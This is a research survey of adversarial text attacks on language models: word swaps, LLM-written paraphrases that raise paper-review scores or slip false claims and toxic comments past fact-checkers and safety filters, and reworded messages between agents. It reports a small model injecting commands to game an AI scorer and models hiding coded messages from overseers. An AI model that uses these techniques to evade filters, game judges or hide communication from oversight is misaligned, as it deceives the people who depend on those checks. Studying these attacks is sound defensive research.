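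The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. If good swaps tend to occur together, because some texts are easier to reword than others, the formula underestimates how many attacks are valid. Hauser and colleagues think it overestimates the number, because a reader who accepts each change separately may still reject the finished text. Nobody judged the complete texts, so the exact range is less reliable than the low ratings for single swaps.

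Chiang and Lee found that only about a fifth of PWWS's swaps used a synonym for the right sense of the word. This helps to explain those ratings, although the finding is based on WordNet rather than on readers' judgments.

These results are compatible with the finding that most altered reviews keep their label, because a label can stay the same when the meaning changes. An attack can therefore fail Hauser and colleagues' test on every swap and still expose a real error in a sentiment classifier. The low ratings are more damaging for the inference task, where a small change in meaning can change the correct answer.

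The wording of the question also affects the results. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two passages "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ, so asking about similarity favours attacks. This may be one reason attack papers reported better ratings than later studies. Workers can also misread a question about meaning. In a trial by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves a sentence's meaning, so the instructions had to explain that fitting the same context was not enough. Even with a clear question, people disagree. In Morris and colleagues' study, only about five of the ten judges typically chose the most common answer.

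### What remains under stricter limits

If most successes depend on bad substitutes, stricter limits should make the attacks much weaker. Morris and colleagues used human ratings to set the revised TextFooler's limits at 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. They also rejected any text in which LanguageTool found a new error. Average ratings for meaning rose to 3.94–4.18. Success rates against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15% across the five datasets, with drops of 71 percentage points on long film reviews and 88 on Yelp.

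The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in success rates. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the others, success rates rose again to between 53% and 87%. Removing the grammar checker added less than two points.

Hauser and colleagues tried limits between these extremes. Their sentence check compared each new version with the original text, whereas TextFooler compares it with the previous version. The table gives success rates against BERT.

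| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | News topics | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The released version of TextFooler, which has a looser sentence check, succeeded 85.0% of the time on news and 90.5% on Yelp, almost as often as with no sentence check. Comparing with the original text was enough to eliminate most of these successes on news and nearly half on Yelp.

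Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is much more robust than the attack papers suggest. They also found that the attacks tend to insert words that are rare in the classifier's training set. On news items, the words that TextFooler removed had appeared there a median of 736 times, and their replacements only 18 times. For BAE, the figures were 617 and 4. In their view, such attacks succeed mainly by giving the model poor data. This is fair when the rare word makes no sense in its sentence. But a classifier that fails on a fitting, uncommon synonym is still making a mistake, and such words also occur in ordinary use.

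Defenders of the attacks can reply that some valid examples remain after filtering. In a review that advised readers to "skip the film" and buy the soundtrack, the stricter version of TextFooler changed "film" to "films", which flipped BERT's label. The ordinary version produces good examples too. It changed "something really rather special" to "something really rather singular" at the end of one review, and nine out of ten judges thought a person had written the result, the same number as for the original. One such case is enough to prove that the model has a flaw, but not to show how common the flaw is.

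It is hard to say how many valid examples the strict limits leave. Chiang and Lee found that many of the examples that pass are just wrong verb forms that LanguageTool overlooked. But the limits also exclude good examples, since Hauser and colleagues' workers accepted some swaps with much lower similarity scores. Hauser and colleagues still see value in the examples that remain, arguing that a success rate of 10% to 20% with valid examples, properly analysed, would be worth much more than 80% to 90% with nonsensical words.

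### Whether readers notice the changes

Morris and colleagues also showed judges both original film reviews and TextFooler's versions, and asked which ones a computer had altered. The judges flagged 57% of the altered reviews and 19% of the originals. They were right 69.2% of the time overall, where guessing would give 50%. With the stricter limits, accuracy fell to 58.8%, so the better examples were also harder to spot.

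Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey were similarly suspicious. They suspected 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals, and correctly picked out 45% of the changed words in the texts they suspected. They suspected 87% of the altered texts whose meaning they found "not clear", but only 26% of those they found "very clear". They were less suspicious of altered texts in which they saw grammatical errors, perhaps because they expect people to make mistakes.

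These figures may overstate how noticeable a typical attack is. Dyrmishi and colleagues selected texts so that light edits and heavy ones, which changed up to 40% of the words, were about equally common. Readers were more suspicious of texts with more changes, and real attacks often change fewer words.

A later study, *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, *Computational Linguistics*, 2025), found a much smaller difference. It used 3,715 ratings of film reviews on a scale from 1 (certainly human) to 5 (certainly altered by a computer). The originals averaged 2.05 and the altered texts 2.42. BAE's texts were rated the most suspicious, at 2.68. Those from TextFooler and the genetic algorithm averaged 2.24 and 2.23, and their difference from the originals was not statistically significant.

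Tonni and colleagues converted their ratings into yes-or-no judgements to compare them with Dyrmishi and colleagues' results. If only ratings of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, readers suspected 27% of the altered texts. If every rating above 1 counts, they suspected 71%, which Tonni and colleagues consider closer to the 60.3% in the earlier survey. But on that looser count readers also suspected 61% of the originals, compared with 21.4% in the earlier survey. The gap between altered and original texts is about ten points on either count, compared with about 39 in the earlier survey, so these readers were worse at telling them apart.

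Readers' expectations also affect their scores. In a smaller survey, Tonni and colleagues told participants that most of the sentences were altered. The average score for originals rose from 2.05 to 2.42, the same score that altered texts had received without the warning.

### Whether a text has to go unnoticed

Tonni and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Yangyi Chen and others, which argues that realistic attacks often don't need to be imperceptible to readers. Someone who wants to get an insult past a content filter needs the target to understand it, but doesn't care if the wording looks odd.

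Tonni and colleagues accept this for some uses but describe two where the text's appearance matters. A fake review has to get past a filter and then persuade shoppers, who will ignore it if it looks machine-made. A phishing email has to get past a spam filter and then look plausible to people who have learned to watch for clumsy writing. They also distinguish imperceptible changes from unsuspicious ones. The recipient of a phishing email has no original to compare it with, so the text only has to seem normal by itself.

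Dyrmishi and colleagues say that the right criteria for judging adversarial text depend on the system under attack, and ask researchers to state which uses they mean. No attack in their survey was best on every criterion. TextFooler's texts mostly kept their sentiment but looked suspicious, while BAE's drew less suspicion but often lost their sentiment. If an attacker needs text that keeps its sentiment and avoids suspicion, a success rate that counts only the model's errors overstates how often the attack works.

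*TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) used 25 versions of published attacks to disguise toxic comments and tweets, and collected 936,742 examples that misled at least one of three small toxicity detectors. Some of these examples are plainly invalid. One attack changed "incompetent idiots running Seattle" to "capable geeks running Seattle", which is no longer much of an insult, so a detector that labels it non-toxic is probably right.

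They filtered the collection in steps and had people judge 200 examples after each one.

| Step | Examples left | Judged toxic | Judged natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw collection | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Remove duplicates | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Remove grammatical errors | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Remove unnatural text | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Remove non-toxic text | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

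Nearly half of the raw collection were duplicates, so a raw count of successful attacks can be badly inflated. The grammar checker made no clear difference to either judgement, and it missed errors such as the one in "Sword is an knucklehead!", which Zhu and colleagues present as a good example. Only the last step, which used two language models to judge toxicity, noticeably improved the labels. With 200 examples per step, each percentage could be off by three to six points.

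The filtered examples still misled systems they were not built to attack. Llama Guard, a safety filter from Meta, missed 77% of those based on Wikipedia comments and 67% of those based on tweets. OpenAI's moderation service missed 22% and 36%. NeMo Guardrails, which used GPT-3.5, missed 9% and 7%, but it flagged about half or more of a smaller set of harmless texts that the same attacks had altered to look toxic. The attack did not cause every miss, because these systems also miss some unaltered toxic comments, but Zhu and colleagues report higher miss rates on the altered comments than on the originals.

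## Rewriting whole passages with large language models

A paraphrase attack replaces a whole sentence or passage with one that is supposed to mean the same. For example, "The staff were rude and our food arrived cold" could become "Our meal had gone cold by the time we got it, and nobody who served us was polite." This version reverses the order of the complaints and changes most of the words.

Rewriting a whole passage gives the attacker far more versions to choose from than swapping words does, and a large language model can write them in fluent, grammatical English. But it is harder to check that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning, because a reader can't just compare each new word with the one it replaced. The reader has to decide whether two different sentences make the same claim, such as whether "the staff weren't polite" means the same as "the staff were rude." Similarity scores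 don't help much because they depend heavily on shared wording.

### From paraphrase networks to language models

In 2018, Iyyer and colleagues trained a neural network to restate a sentence in a chosen grammatical structure, and used the results as adversarial examples. Researchers soon began using language models to write adversarial text. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, trace attacks on fact-checkers from 2019 and 2020, when models such as Grover and GPT-2 wrote the misleading claims. In 2023, Xu and colleagues prompted a large language model to write adversarial examples against itself. PAIR, also from 2023, uses one model to revise a prompt repeatedly until a second model does what the attacker wants, but it doesn't require the revisions to keep the prompt's meaning.

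An attack that does try to preserve the meaning can repeat these steps:

1. An attacking model writes several versions of the passage.
2. A program discards versions that differ too much in meaning or read badly.
3. The target model labels or scores the rest.
4. The attacking model receives these versions with their scores and writes new ones.

Finally, the attacker keeps the version that best achieves their goal. Not every attack uses all four steps. Some attackers generate a fixed set of versions and pick the most damaging one, and others have people check afterwards whether the meaning was preserved.

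### Attacking models that review papers

Some academic conferences have begun testing language models as aids to peer review. A model used this way is an LLM judge, which *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines as a language model that evaluates one or more inputs according to given instructions and criteria. It may return a score, a ranking or a choice.

Earlier attacks on model reviewers often used prompt injection, in which the model follows an instruction hidden in text it should treat as data. Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested whether an author could raise a paper's score just by rewording the abstract. The reviewers were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, using the review instructions of five machine learning and language conferences. The test set had 128 rejected papers per conference.

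In each of 32 rounds, the attacking model wrote eight versions of the abstract. The attack discarded any version with a similarity score below 0.85 or a perplexity more than 1.2 times the original's. It inserted each remaining version into the paper and averaged eight review scores for it, so a full attack took up to 2,048 queries. The table gives average scores for four of the conferences, with Sonnet 4 as the attacker.

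| Conference (scale) | Original | Plain paraphrase | Attacker sees only the abstract | Attacker sees the whole paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS (1–6) | 2.3 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| ICML (1–5) | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| ICLR (0–10) | 4.2 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| AAAI (1–8) | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 5.5 |

(The caption in the paper swaps the last two columns, but its discussion of the results fits the order given here.)

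Some of the increase may be luck. Kaneko included only papers that the model reviewers had scored below half the maximum, and papers selected for low scores tend to do better when scored again. Plain paraphrases should benefit from this too, but they gained only 0.2 to 0.5 points. The attack also keeps the best of about 250 noisy average scores, which could inflate its result further.

Three doctoral students compared 64 of the abstracts with the originals, on a scale where 0 meant a completely different meaning and 2 meant exactly the same. Their average ratings were 1.7, 1.7 and 1.8 for the attack, about the same as for plain paraphrases. PAIR's abstracts averaged only 0.5 to 0.7. If nobody gave a 0, an average of 1.7 means that about three in ten abstracts were rated as having a partly different meaning.

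A review score also has no single correct value. On ICLR papers, the models scored the originals 0.4 points lower than the human reviewers had, and the attacked versions roughly one to two points higher than the reviewers had. But the reviewers had not read the reworded abstracts, which might have impressed them too. Better evidence of a flaw is that larger score increases barely correlated with more positive written comments from the models.

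### Attacking fact-checkers with persuasion

Leite and colleagues attacked systems that label a claim true or false. They prompted Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to rewrite claims about facts in Wikipedia using 23 persuasion techniques, such as slogans, vague wording and appeals to popularity, while keeping the factual content. A trained annotator then checked 30 rewritten claims per technique against the evidence, without seeing the originals. The researchers dropped eight techniques for which 80% or fewer of the claims kept their label. For the other 15, an average of 90.2% of the claims kept their label.

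The table gives accuracy on FEVER, a set of short claims, when the fact-checkers also receive the correct evidence.

| Claims | RoBERTa | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3% | 90.3% | 91.4% |
| Random synonym swaps | 84.5% | 81.5% | 83.3% |
| Neutral paraphrase | 91.2% | 86.7% | 87.6% |
| Persuasion, random technique | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.0% |
| Persuasion, most damaging of 15 | 16.4% | 12.7% | 15.0% |

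The fourth row can be compared fairly with neutral paraphrasing, since both rewrite each claim once. Persuasive rewriting did several times as much damage. It also worked against a version of Llama 3 that had no training on these datasets, so the weakness doesn't come only from fine-tuning.

The last row is less reliable because the attacker picks the most damaging of 15 versions of each claim, and will often pick a faulty one. About one rewrite in ten failed the label check, mostly because the annotator could no longer tell whether it was true. If these failures were spread at random, 79% of claims would have at least one faulty version among the 15.

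Most of the resulting errors were also of little use to someone trying to get false claims accepted. On FEVER, with evidence available, a random technique made RoBERTa accept 7% of the false claims it had previously caught, but reject 39% of the true claims.

### Whether added rhetoric changes a claim

One false claim in the collection is that "One Dance" was Drake's first number one single in 34 countries. The correct number, according to the evidence, is 15. Rewritten as an appeal to popularity, the claim became that "Everyone is celebrating" the song as his first number one in 34 countries, and the fact-checker accepted it. The rewrite keeps the false number, so the correct label is still false, but it adds a claim about how people feel.

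Such an addition does no harm to the test when the claim is false, but it causes more trouble when the claim is true. If the evidence confirms a chart position but not that everyone is celebrating it, a fact-checker could reasonably reject the sentence. Some of the 39% may therefore be disagreements about what the sentences mean.

Vague wording is harder to judge. One rewrite changed the claim that Malaysian plover eggs take 50 days to incubate into a claim that "the species" incubates them for approximately one and a half months. According to the evidence, incubation takes about 30 days, so the new claim is still wrong, but it no longer names the bird. Another rewrite changed the description of a film's ending from "unrelated to Thanksgiving" to having "a nuanced disconnect from the holiday season". The film ends with a Thanksgiving dinner, so the original claim is false, but it is hard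 to say what would make the new one true or false.

Vague wording was the most effective technique, and got 38% of false claims past RoBERTa on FEVER despite the evidence. The annotator judged that 28 of the 30 vague claims in the sample kept their label. But Leite and colleagues cite earlier work in which human fact-checkers often disagreed about vague claims, so one person's judgment is weak evidence that the labels were preserved.

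Repetition gives cleaner evidence. One rewrite consisted of "The Hunger Games" written three times, followed by the false claim that the series has three films. This adds no claim and removes no detail, but repetition still got 25% of false claims accepted on FEVER and 10% on FEVEROUS, which has longer claims.

Similarity scores can't settle such cases. Leite and colleagues chose not to filter by similarity because one slogan that kept the false claim scored only 0.45. They required only that the label stay the same. Many of their texts therefore count as adversarial examples because the correct answer hasn't changed, but they don't preserve the full meaning.

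### People and a language model as attackers

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, compared human attackers with Llama 3.3. They attacked a small classifier that labels personal stories as truthful or deceptive with 78% accuracy. Each attacker rewrote a story so that the classifier would give the opposite label, with up to ten attempts and feedback after each one. The experiment used only stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence.

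The correct label here depends on whether the events happened, so changing a story's style can't change its label. To check the content, 349 other people rated how well each version followed from a three-sentence summary of the original. Llama's versions were rated as highly as the originals. The human versions were rated lower, and Pfründer and colleagues excluded the 70 lowest-rated ones, almost a quarter. This check is loose, because a rewrite can change many details and still fit a short summary.

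| | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive stories made to look truthful | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Truthful stories made to look deceptive | 52.2% | 4.2% |

People adapted their changes to the goal. To make a lie look truthful, they used more sensory detail relative to words about thinking, and to make a true story look like a lie, they did the reverse. In both cases, Llama shifted its text towards sensory detail, which the classifier associates with truth. Pfründer and colleagues suggest that Llama's training to be honest and helpful left it without a good representation of how liars write, but this is a guess based on one attacking model and one classifier.

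They then ran a control that most attack studies omit, asking Llama to paraphrase the stories without mentioning deception. One plain paraphrase made 35.4% of the deceptive stories look truthful to the classifier, compared with 53.8% for the first attempt of the deliberate attack. Paraphrasing without trying to fool the classifier therefore achieved about two thirds of the attack's first-attempt success. Further attempts with feedback raised the attack's success to 90.6%, but ten plain paraphrases would also have succeeded more often than one.

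### How much harmless rewording changes answers

People phrase the same question in many ways without meaning to mislead. If this ordinary rewording changes a model's answers, an evaluation should count only the errors an attack causes beyond those ordinary rewording would cause.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this ordinary sensitivity in 13 models, including GPT-4.1. A language model paraphrased factual and mathematical questions, and two automatic checks removed any paraphrases that changed the meaning. Human annotators confirmed that 92% to 98% of about 1,250 sampled pairs had the same meaning.

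Paraphrasing usually lowered average accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points. On school maths problems, GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on the original questions and 89.7% across the paraphrases. Results on individual questions were much less stable. Faghih and colleagues compared the result on each original question with the most common result across its paraphrases. In the worst case, 23% of questions switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These changes partly cancelled out, so most of them did not show in the average.

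*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found the same pattern in models that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Paraphrasing the questions had no measurable effect on accuracy but changed 8% to 23% of the answers. Studies that report only averages can miss such changes. For example, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on 262 prompts and their paraphrases, and found no reliable change in how often the models put one subject first in a decision. Individual decisions could still have changed in both directions.

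The type of change also affects accuracy. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six multiple-choice exams. The table gives the average percentage-point drop in accuracy from the most harmful change of each type.

| Model | Paraphrase | Typos, spacing and other word-level noise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.7 | 9.3 |
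| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.9 | 7.5 |

Paraphrasing did little harm to two of these models. Romanou and colleagues note that GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by standardising their language.

Accuracy looks far lower when a model must solve every version of a problem. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, gave eight open models about 20 rewordings of each problem. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, solved 93.4% of school maths problems as originally worded, but only 38.2% in every version. Small error rates on each version can add up to a drop about this large. A model that fails each rewording 4.4% of the time, independently, would get all 20 right only 41% of the time.

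Some of the rewordings may also be invalid, because only a language model checked them. In the example Thakur and colleagues print, Phi-4 fails a problem about the thickness of four books after the problem was rewritten as a series of questions. Phi-4 replied that it lacked information, which may have been correct, since the printed part of the rewrite gives none of the thicknesses.

The newest models are steadier but still inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of four closely related questions that are easy for people, and asks each question several times. On the text-only groups, the nine best models had an 83% to 97% chance of getting all four questions right four times each. GPT-6.2 Astra did best overall.

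These figures measure more than sensitivity to wording. The related questions change names, order or details, and sometimes the answer. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that some earlier model had failed. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others, even though the wording stayed the same. If researchers asked each version only once, with some randomness in the answers, they would mistake part of this inconsistency for an effect of rewording.

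### Whether word swaps still work

TextFooler and similar attacks need a confidence score, which many chat models don't provide. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) instead has the model state its confidence in words. The attack then ranks and replaces words much as TextFooler does.

In Leite and colleagues' tests, even replacing about 10% of the words with random synonyms lowered the accuracy of the two 7–8-billion-parameter language models on FEVER by 8 to 9 percentage points. Some of these swaps must have changed the claim's meaning, because the method, like PWWS, ignores word senses.

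Word-swap searches can also fail. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) attacked a RoBERTa-based detector of machine-written text by replacing words with substitutes from BERT. In 49 of 50 texts, the search found no swap worth making, probably because the detector relies on patterns spread across the whole text. Translating the texts into French, then German and back into English fooled the detector only 2% of the time, so a full rewrite can also be a weak attack, particularly when no search guides it.

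All of these targets are small, and so are the more recent language models that Liang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues included in their 2026 attacks. It is still unclear how often a well-run synonym search would mislead a leading model of late 2026 while keeping the text's meaning.

### Transfer between models

An attacker who can't query the target needs examples that transfer from another model. Kaneko optimised abstracts against one reviewing model and had the other models score them. The scores are averages across the five conferences. The original papers averaged 2.7.

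| Model | Same reviewer as in the attack | Different reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Sonnet 4 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

Between about a third and three fifths of the gain carried over when a different model scored the abstracts, so keeping the reviewing model secret would weaken the attack but not stop it. These results are also better evidence for the attack than the main scores, because a high score that one model gave by chance is no reason to expect a high score from another.

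Attacks transfer more easily between models that share weaknesses. Leite and colleagues' random persuasion techniques, which weren't tuned to any fact-checker, lowered all three models' scores by 14 to 18 points on FEVER with evidence. Thakur and colleagues found that largely the same kinds of rewording did the most harm across their eight models, although some models were much more sensitive than others.

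The newest models also share some failures. In one group of spatial reasoning questions in Kelly and colleagues' test, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, which accounted for 78 of the group's 89 wrong answers. Nobody had searched for a question that would mislead all the models, but an attacker could search for such cases by querying one model, then try them against another that they have no access to query.

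## What would count as an adversarial example between agents

A classifier returns a label, which a person can mark as right or wrong. An agent that receives a message may instead book an appointment, place an order or write to a third agent, so a definition of adversarial examples for agents has to refer to the action that follows a message. It also has to specify whose interpretation determines whether two messages mean the same thing.

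### From a wrong label to a worse action

Suppose one agent would normally send another the message m, and an attacker gets it replaced with m′. The new message is adversarial if a competent reader would take it to mean the same as m, but it leads the receiving agent to a worse action.

In symbols, let c be everything else the agent has to go on, such as its instructions and earlier messages. Let A(m, c) be the action it takes, and V the value of that action to the person the agent works for. Then m′ is adversarial if it means the same as m to a competent reader who knows c, and

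E[V(A(m′, c))] < E[V(A(m, c))]

E stands for the average over many runs, which the definition needs because agents don't always act the same way on the same input. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeatedly gave agents identical requests. The agents' consistency score was 0.87 for which tools they used and in what order, but only 0.69 for the details they passed to those tools. If an agent books the right appointment in 95 of 100 runs after reading m and in 70 of 100 after reading m′, then m′ is adversarial, even though the agent still usually books the right appointment. A test with one run of each message would often miss the difference.

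The action must also be worse, not just different. If two open appointment slots suit a patient equally well, a rewording that moves her from one to the other does no harm.

De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) define the opposite property in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*. An agent is semantically invariant if it gives equivalent solutions to a problem and to any rewording with exactly the same correct solutions. The most stable model they tested, Qwen3-30B, gave effectively unchanged answers 79.6% of the time across 19 science and maths problems. They judged this by cosine similarity to a reference solution, which is a crude measure.

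Researchers defined adversarial messages by their effect on actions before language-model agents became common. In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023), the attacker picks the altered message that most lowers the probability of the other agents choosing their best actions. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, use gradients to decide which message to alter, which agent to mislead and when. The agents in this research learn by trial and error and usually exchange lists of numbers, so the attacker only has to keep the numerical change small. When agents exchange messages in ordinary language, a competent reader has to compare the altered message with the original.

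### When "clinic" becomes "hospital"

SSCAE's swap of "clinic" for "hospital" did not change a complaint's correct label, but the same swap could matter much more when an agent is arranging appointments.

In a hypothetical system, one agent reads patients' requests and reports to a second agent, which schedules their appointments. The first agent writes that a woman's rash has not cleared and that she needs a review at the clinic this week. An attacker changes "clinic" to "hospital", and the scheduler sends her to a hospital an hour away.

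If the clinic and the hospital are separate places, the attacker has changed the meaning of the message and made it false. The scheduler has made no mistake, because a human receptionist who read the altered message would have made the same booking.

Now suppose the only skin clinic is inside the hospital, and staff call it both "the clinic" and "the hospital". A receptionist would book the same slot from either message. If the scheduler reacts to "hospital" by requesting an emergency bed, the altered message is an adversarial example.

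The swap is harder to judge when the word only gives background. The report might say that the woman was last seen "at the clinic in May", and the attacker might change "clinic" to "hospital". The requested appointment is the same, but one receptionist might infer from a hospital visit that the rash is serious and look for an earlier slot, while another equally competent one might not.

Whether a change preserves the meaning therefore depends on what the reader knows and has to decide, and a similarity score measures neither. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) describes rewording instructions for a robot, such as picking up a bowl and placing it on a plate. One rewrite used "drop", which means a different movement, yet its cosine similarity to the original was 0.93. A judge comparing the meanings rejected 115 of the 118 rewrites that failed the checks, and the similarity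 threshold rejected three.

Experts in the task can serve as the competent readers. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten doctors and five language models to decide from written descriptions whether each patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. The researchers then changed details that should rarely affect these decisions, such as how anxious or colourful the patient's language was. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the doctors on the original descriptions (91.7% against 90.5%), but its accuracy fell by about 10 points when the language became more colourful.

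Some of the rewrites might have changed a medically relevant detail, so Gourabathina and colleagues also separately analyzed the cases where most doctors gave the same recommendation for both versions. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points, and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's fell by 14.2. The doctors' accuracy barely changed, but the choice of cases almost guaranteed this.

These were ordinary variations that nobody had designed to mislead a model, and the models are no longer among the best. Some rewrites changed the patient's gender, which changes the meaning even if it doesn't affect the treatment. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no decision doesn't prove two descriptions are clinically equivalent. A doctor might recommend a visit in both cases for different reasons. If competent readers act differently on two messages, the meaning has probably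 changed, but it may have changed even when they act the same, in ways that matter for another decision.

### Commands, lies and codes

An attacker can mislead the scheduler in several other ways, and the competent reader helps to tell them apart.

| Kind of message | Example | How a competent reader would react |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | A reworded request for the same appointment | Books the same appointment |
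| Prompt injection | A patient's letter with an order to the scheduler to put this patient first | Sees an order from someone with no right to give it |
| False or persuasive claim | A report that the clinic has closed | Is misled too, unless they check |
| Covert message | A routine report whose wording tells an accomplice which slot to keep free | Notices nothing unusual |

Prompt injection is harder to define between agents than in a document, because agents often have good reason to send each other instructions. For example, a scheduling agent should act when another agent asks it to book an appointment. The same request is an injection if it comes from a patient's letter and the scheduling agent treats it as an instruction from the other agent.

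In an experiment reported in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama 2 model on 120 invented documents that mentioned injection attacks, then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When told that another language model would score the reviews, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases, and got a score of 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10. It never tried this when told that people would score them. A person would have spotted the injected command at once, whereas the reworded abstracts in Kaneko's attack on model reviewers contained no such command.

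A false claim misleads through its meaning, so a model that accepts it may have read it correctly. True claims can also mislead. *SoK*, a review of research on the security of multi-agent systems (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), cites work in which individually truthful reports led a group of agents to a false belief. An agent could mislead the scheduler this way by reporting every missed appointment at one clinic and none of the kept ones.

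Covert messages can look very similar to adversarial examples, since both may rely on small changes of wording that leave the visible meaning intact. They differ in that the receiver of a covert message has to know the code, while the victim of an adversarial example knows nothing about the attack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes experiments in which language models hid messages from equally capable overseers through subtle word choices, without any training in how to do so. The models did better when sender and receiver shared knowledge that the overseer lacked.

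One text can also belong to two categories. If an attacker rewords an injection so that a filter no longer detects it, the text is an adversarial example against the filter and an injection against the agent that the filter protects.

### How surveys of agent security classify threats

Hammond and colleagues treat AI agents as extensions of the people they represent, so an attacker can harm a person by extracting information from that person's agent or manipulating what it does. They also list swarms of agents that attack together, failures that spread from one agent to the next, and threats that are hard or impossible to detect. Schroeder de Witt, who contributed to that report, expanded its list to eleven kinds of threat, including one he calls adversarial stealth. Neither list separately includes messages altered to mislead the receiver without changing their meaning, though both are broad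 enough to cover them.

Both works cite research on attacks that no observer could detect from an agent's behaviour alone, and on hidden triggers that are undetectable even with full access to the model. Most reworded messages would be much easier to detect, at least for someone who could compare them with the original.

Schroeder de Witt argues that when attacks are stealthy and any teammate might be malicious, the safest response may be to stop cooperating, which destroys the benefit of having a team. A scheduler that asked a person to confirm every request, for example, would be hard to fool but would save little work. Reworded messages make this problem worse because nothing in the text makes one request more suspicious than another.

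The review by Yang and colleagues appeared in September 2026 and covers 197 works. It classifies an attack by where the attacker starts, what the attack passes through and what finally fails. The attacker may be outside the system, be one of its users, control one or more of its agents, or control shared parts such as the memory or the program that routes messages. From there, the attack can pass through six points:

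- the admission of new inputs or agents
- messages between agents
- shared memory and other stored information
- delegated permissions and the actions they allow
- group decisions
- the system's own monitoring

Yang and colleagues then group the outcomes into seven kinds of failure. Harmful influence can spread beyond the agent it first reached, agents that should judge independently can stop doing so, and group decisions can be corrupted. The system can also drift from its objective, leak private information, give an instruction more authority than its author had, or become unavailable. They also identify eight common routes from a starting point to a failure, one of which includes intercepting and rewriting messages between agents.

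Suppose a patient rewords a letter and the scheduler makes a worse booking as a result. The attack enters from outside the system as an input, passes through a message and ends in an action. The type of failure is less clear, because Yang and colleagues don't count lower accuracy as a security failure unless it breaks a stated rule about what the system must protect. A study would have to state such a rule in advance, for example that outsiders must not be able to change a patient's priority.

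They also classify effects by what the interaction between agents contributes. An effect is inherited if it would be much the same with a single agent, amplified if interaction makes it more likely or more harmful, and composition-induced if it appears only when agents or steps are combined. A final category covers failures that make no sense for a single agent, such as collusion.

By this standard, many adversarial peer messages would be inherited problems. If the scheduler makes the same mistake when a person types the reworded request, its model is brittle whether or not another agent is involved. The effect becomes amplified if, for example, three more agents order transport, tests and a bed because of the wrong booking. Yang and colleagues found 21 evaluations of inherited or amplified effects, but only six of them compared the group with a single agent.

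### What a practical attack would need

The research on classifiers makes it plausible that such messages exist. For them to be a practical threat, the following must also be true:

1. A message that misleads one model also misleads the model that runs the receiving agent.
2. The attacker can test messages on the receiving agent or on a good imitation of it.
3. The message arrives with its wording intact.
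4. The small shift it causes in the model is enough to change an action.
5. Nobody checks the action before it does harm.

An attacker who can't test messages on the real agent has to develop them on another model and rely on them transferring, and transfer was only partial in Kaneko's tests. An agent also reads each message alongside its own instructions and history, which the attacker may not know. In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) found transfer harder for messages between agents than for direct changes to a model's input, but their agents exchanged internal vectors, not text. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar models, which would share weaknesses and make transfer easier. If the attacker and the scheduler use the same model, the remaining obstacle is the difference in context.

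Testing wordings on the scheduler itself is difficult for an attacker. The scheduler returns no confidence score to guide a word-swapping search, and a hundred slightly different requests for one patient would leave a hundred records and perhaps several real bookings. To avoid this, the attacker could rent the same model and write plausible instructions for it, but the imitation may react differently from the real agent. An attacker who controls another agent in the system is better placed, because they can see the genuine messages and how the scheduler responded.

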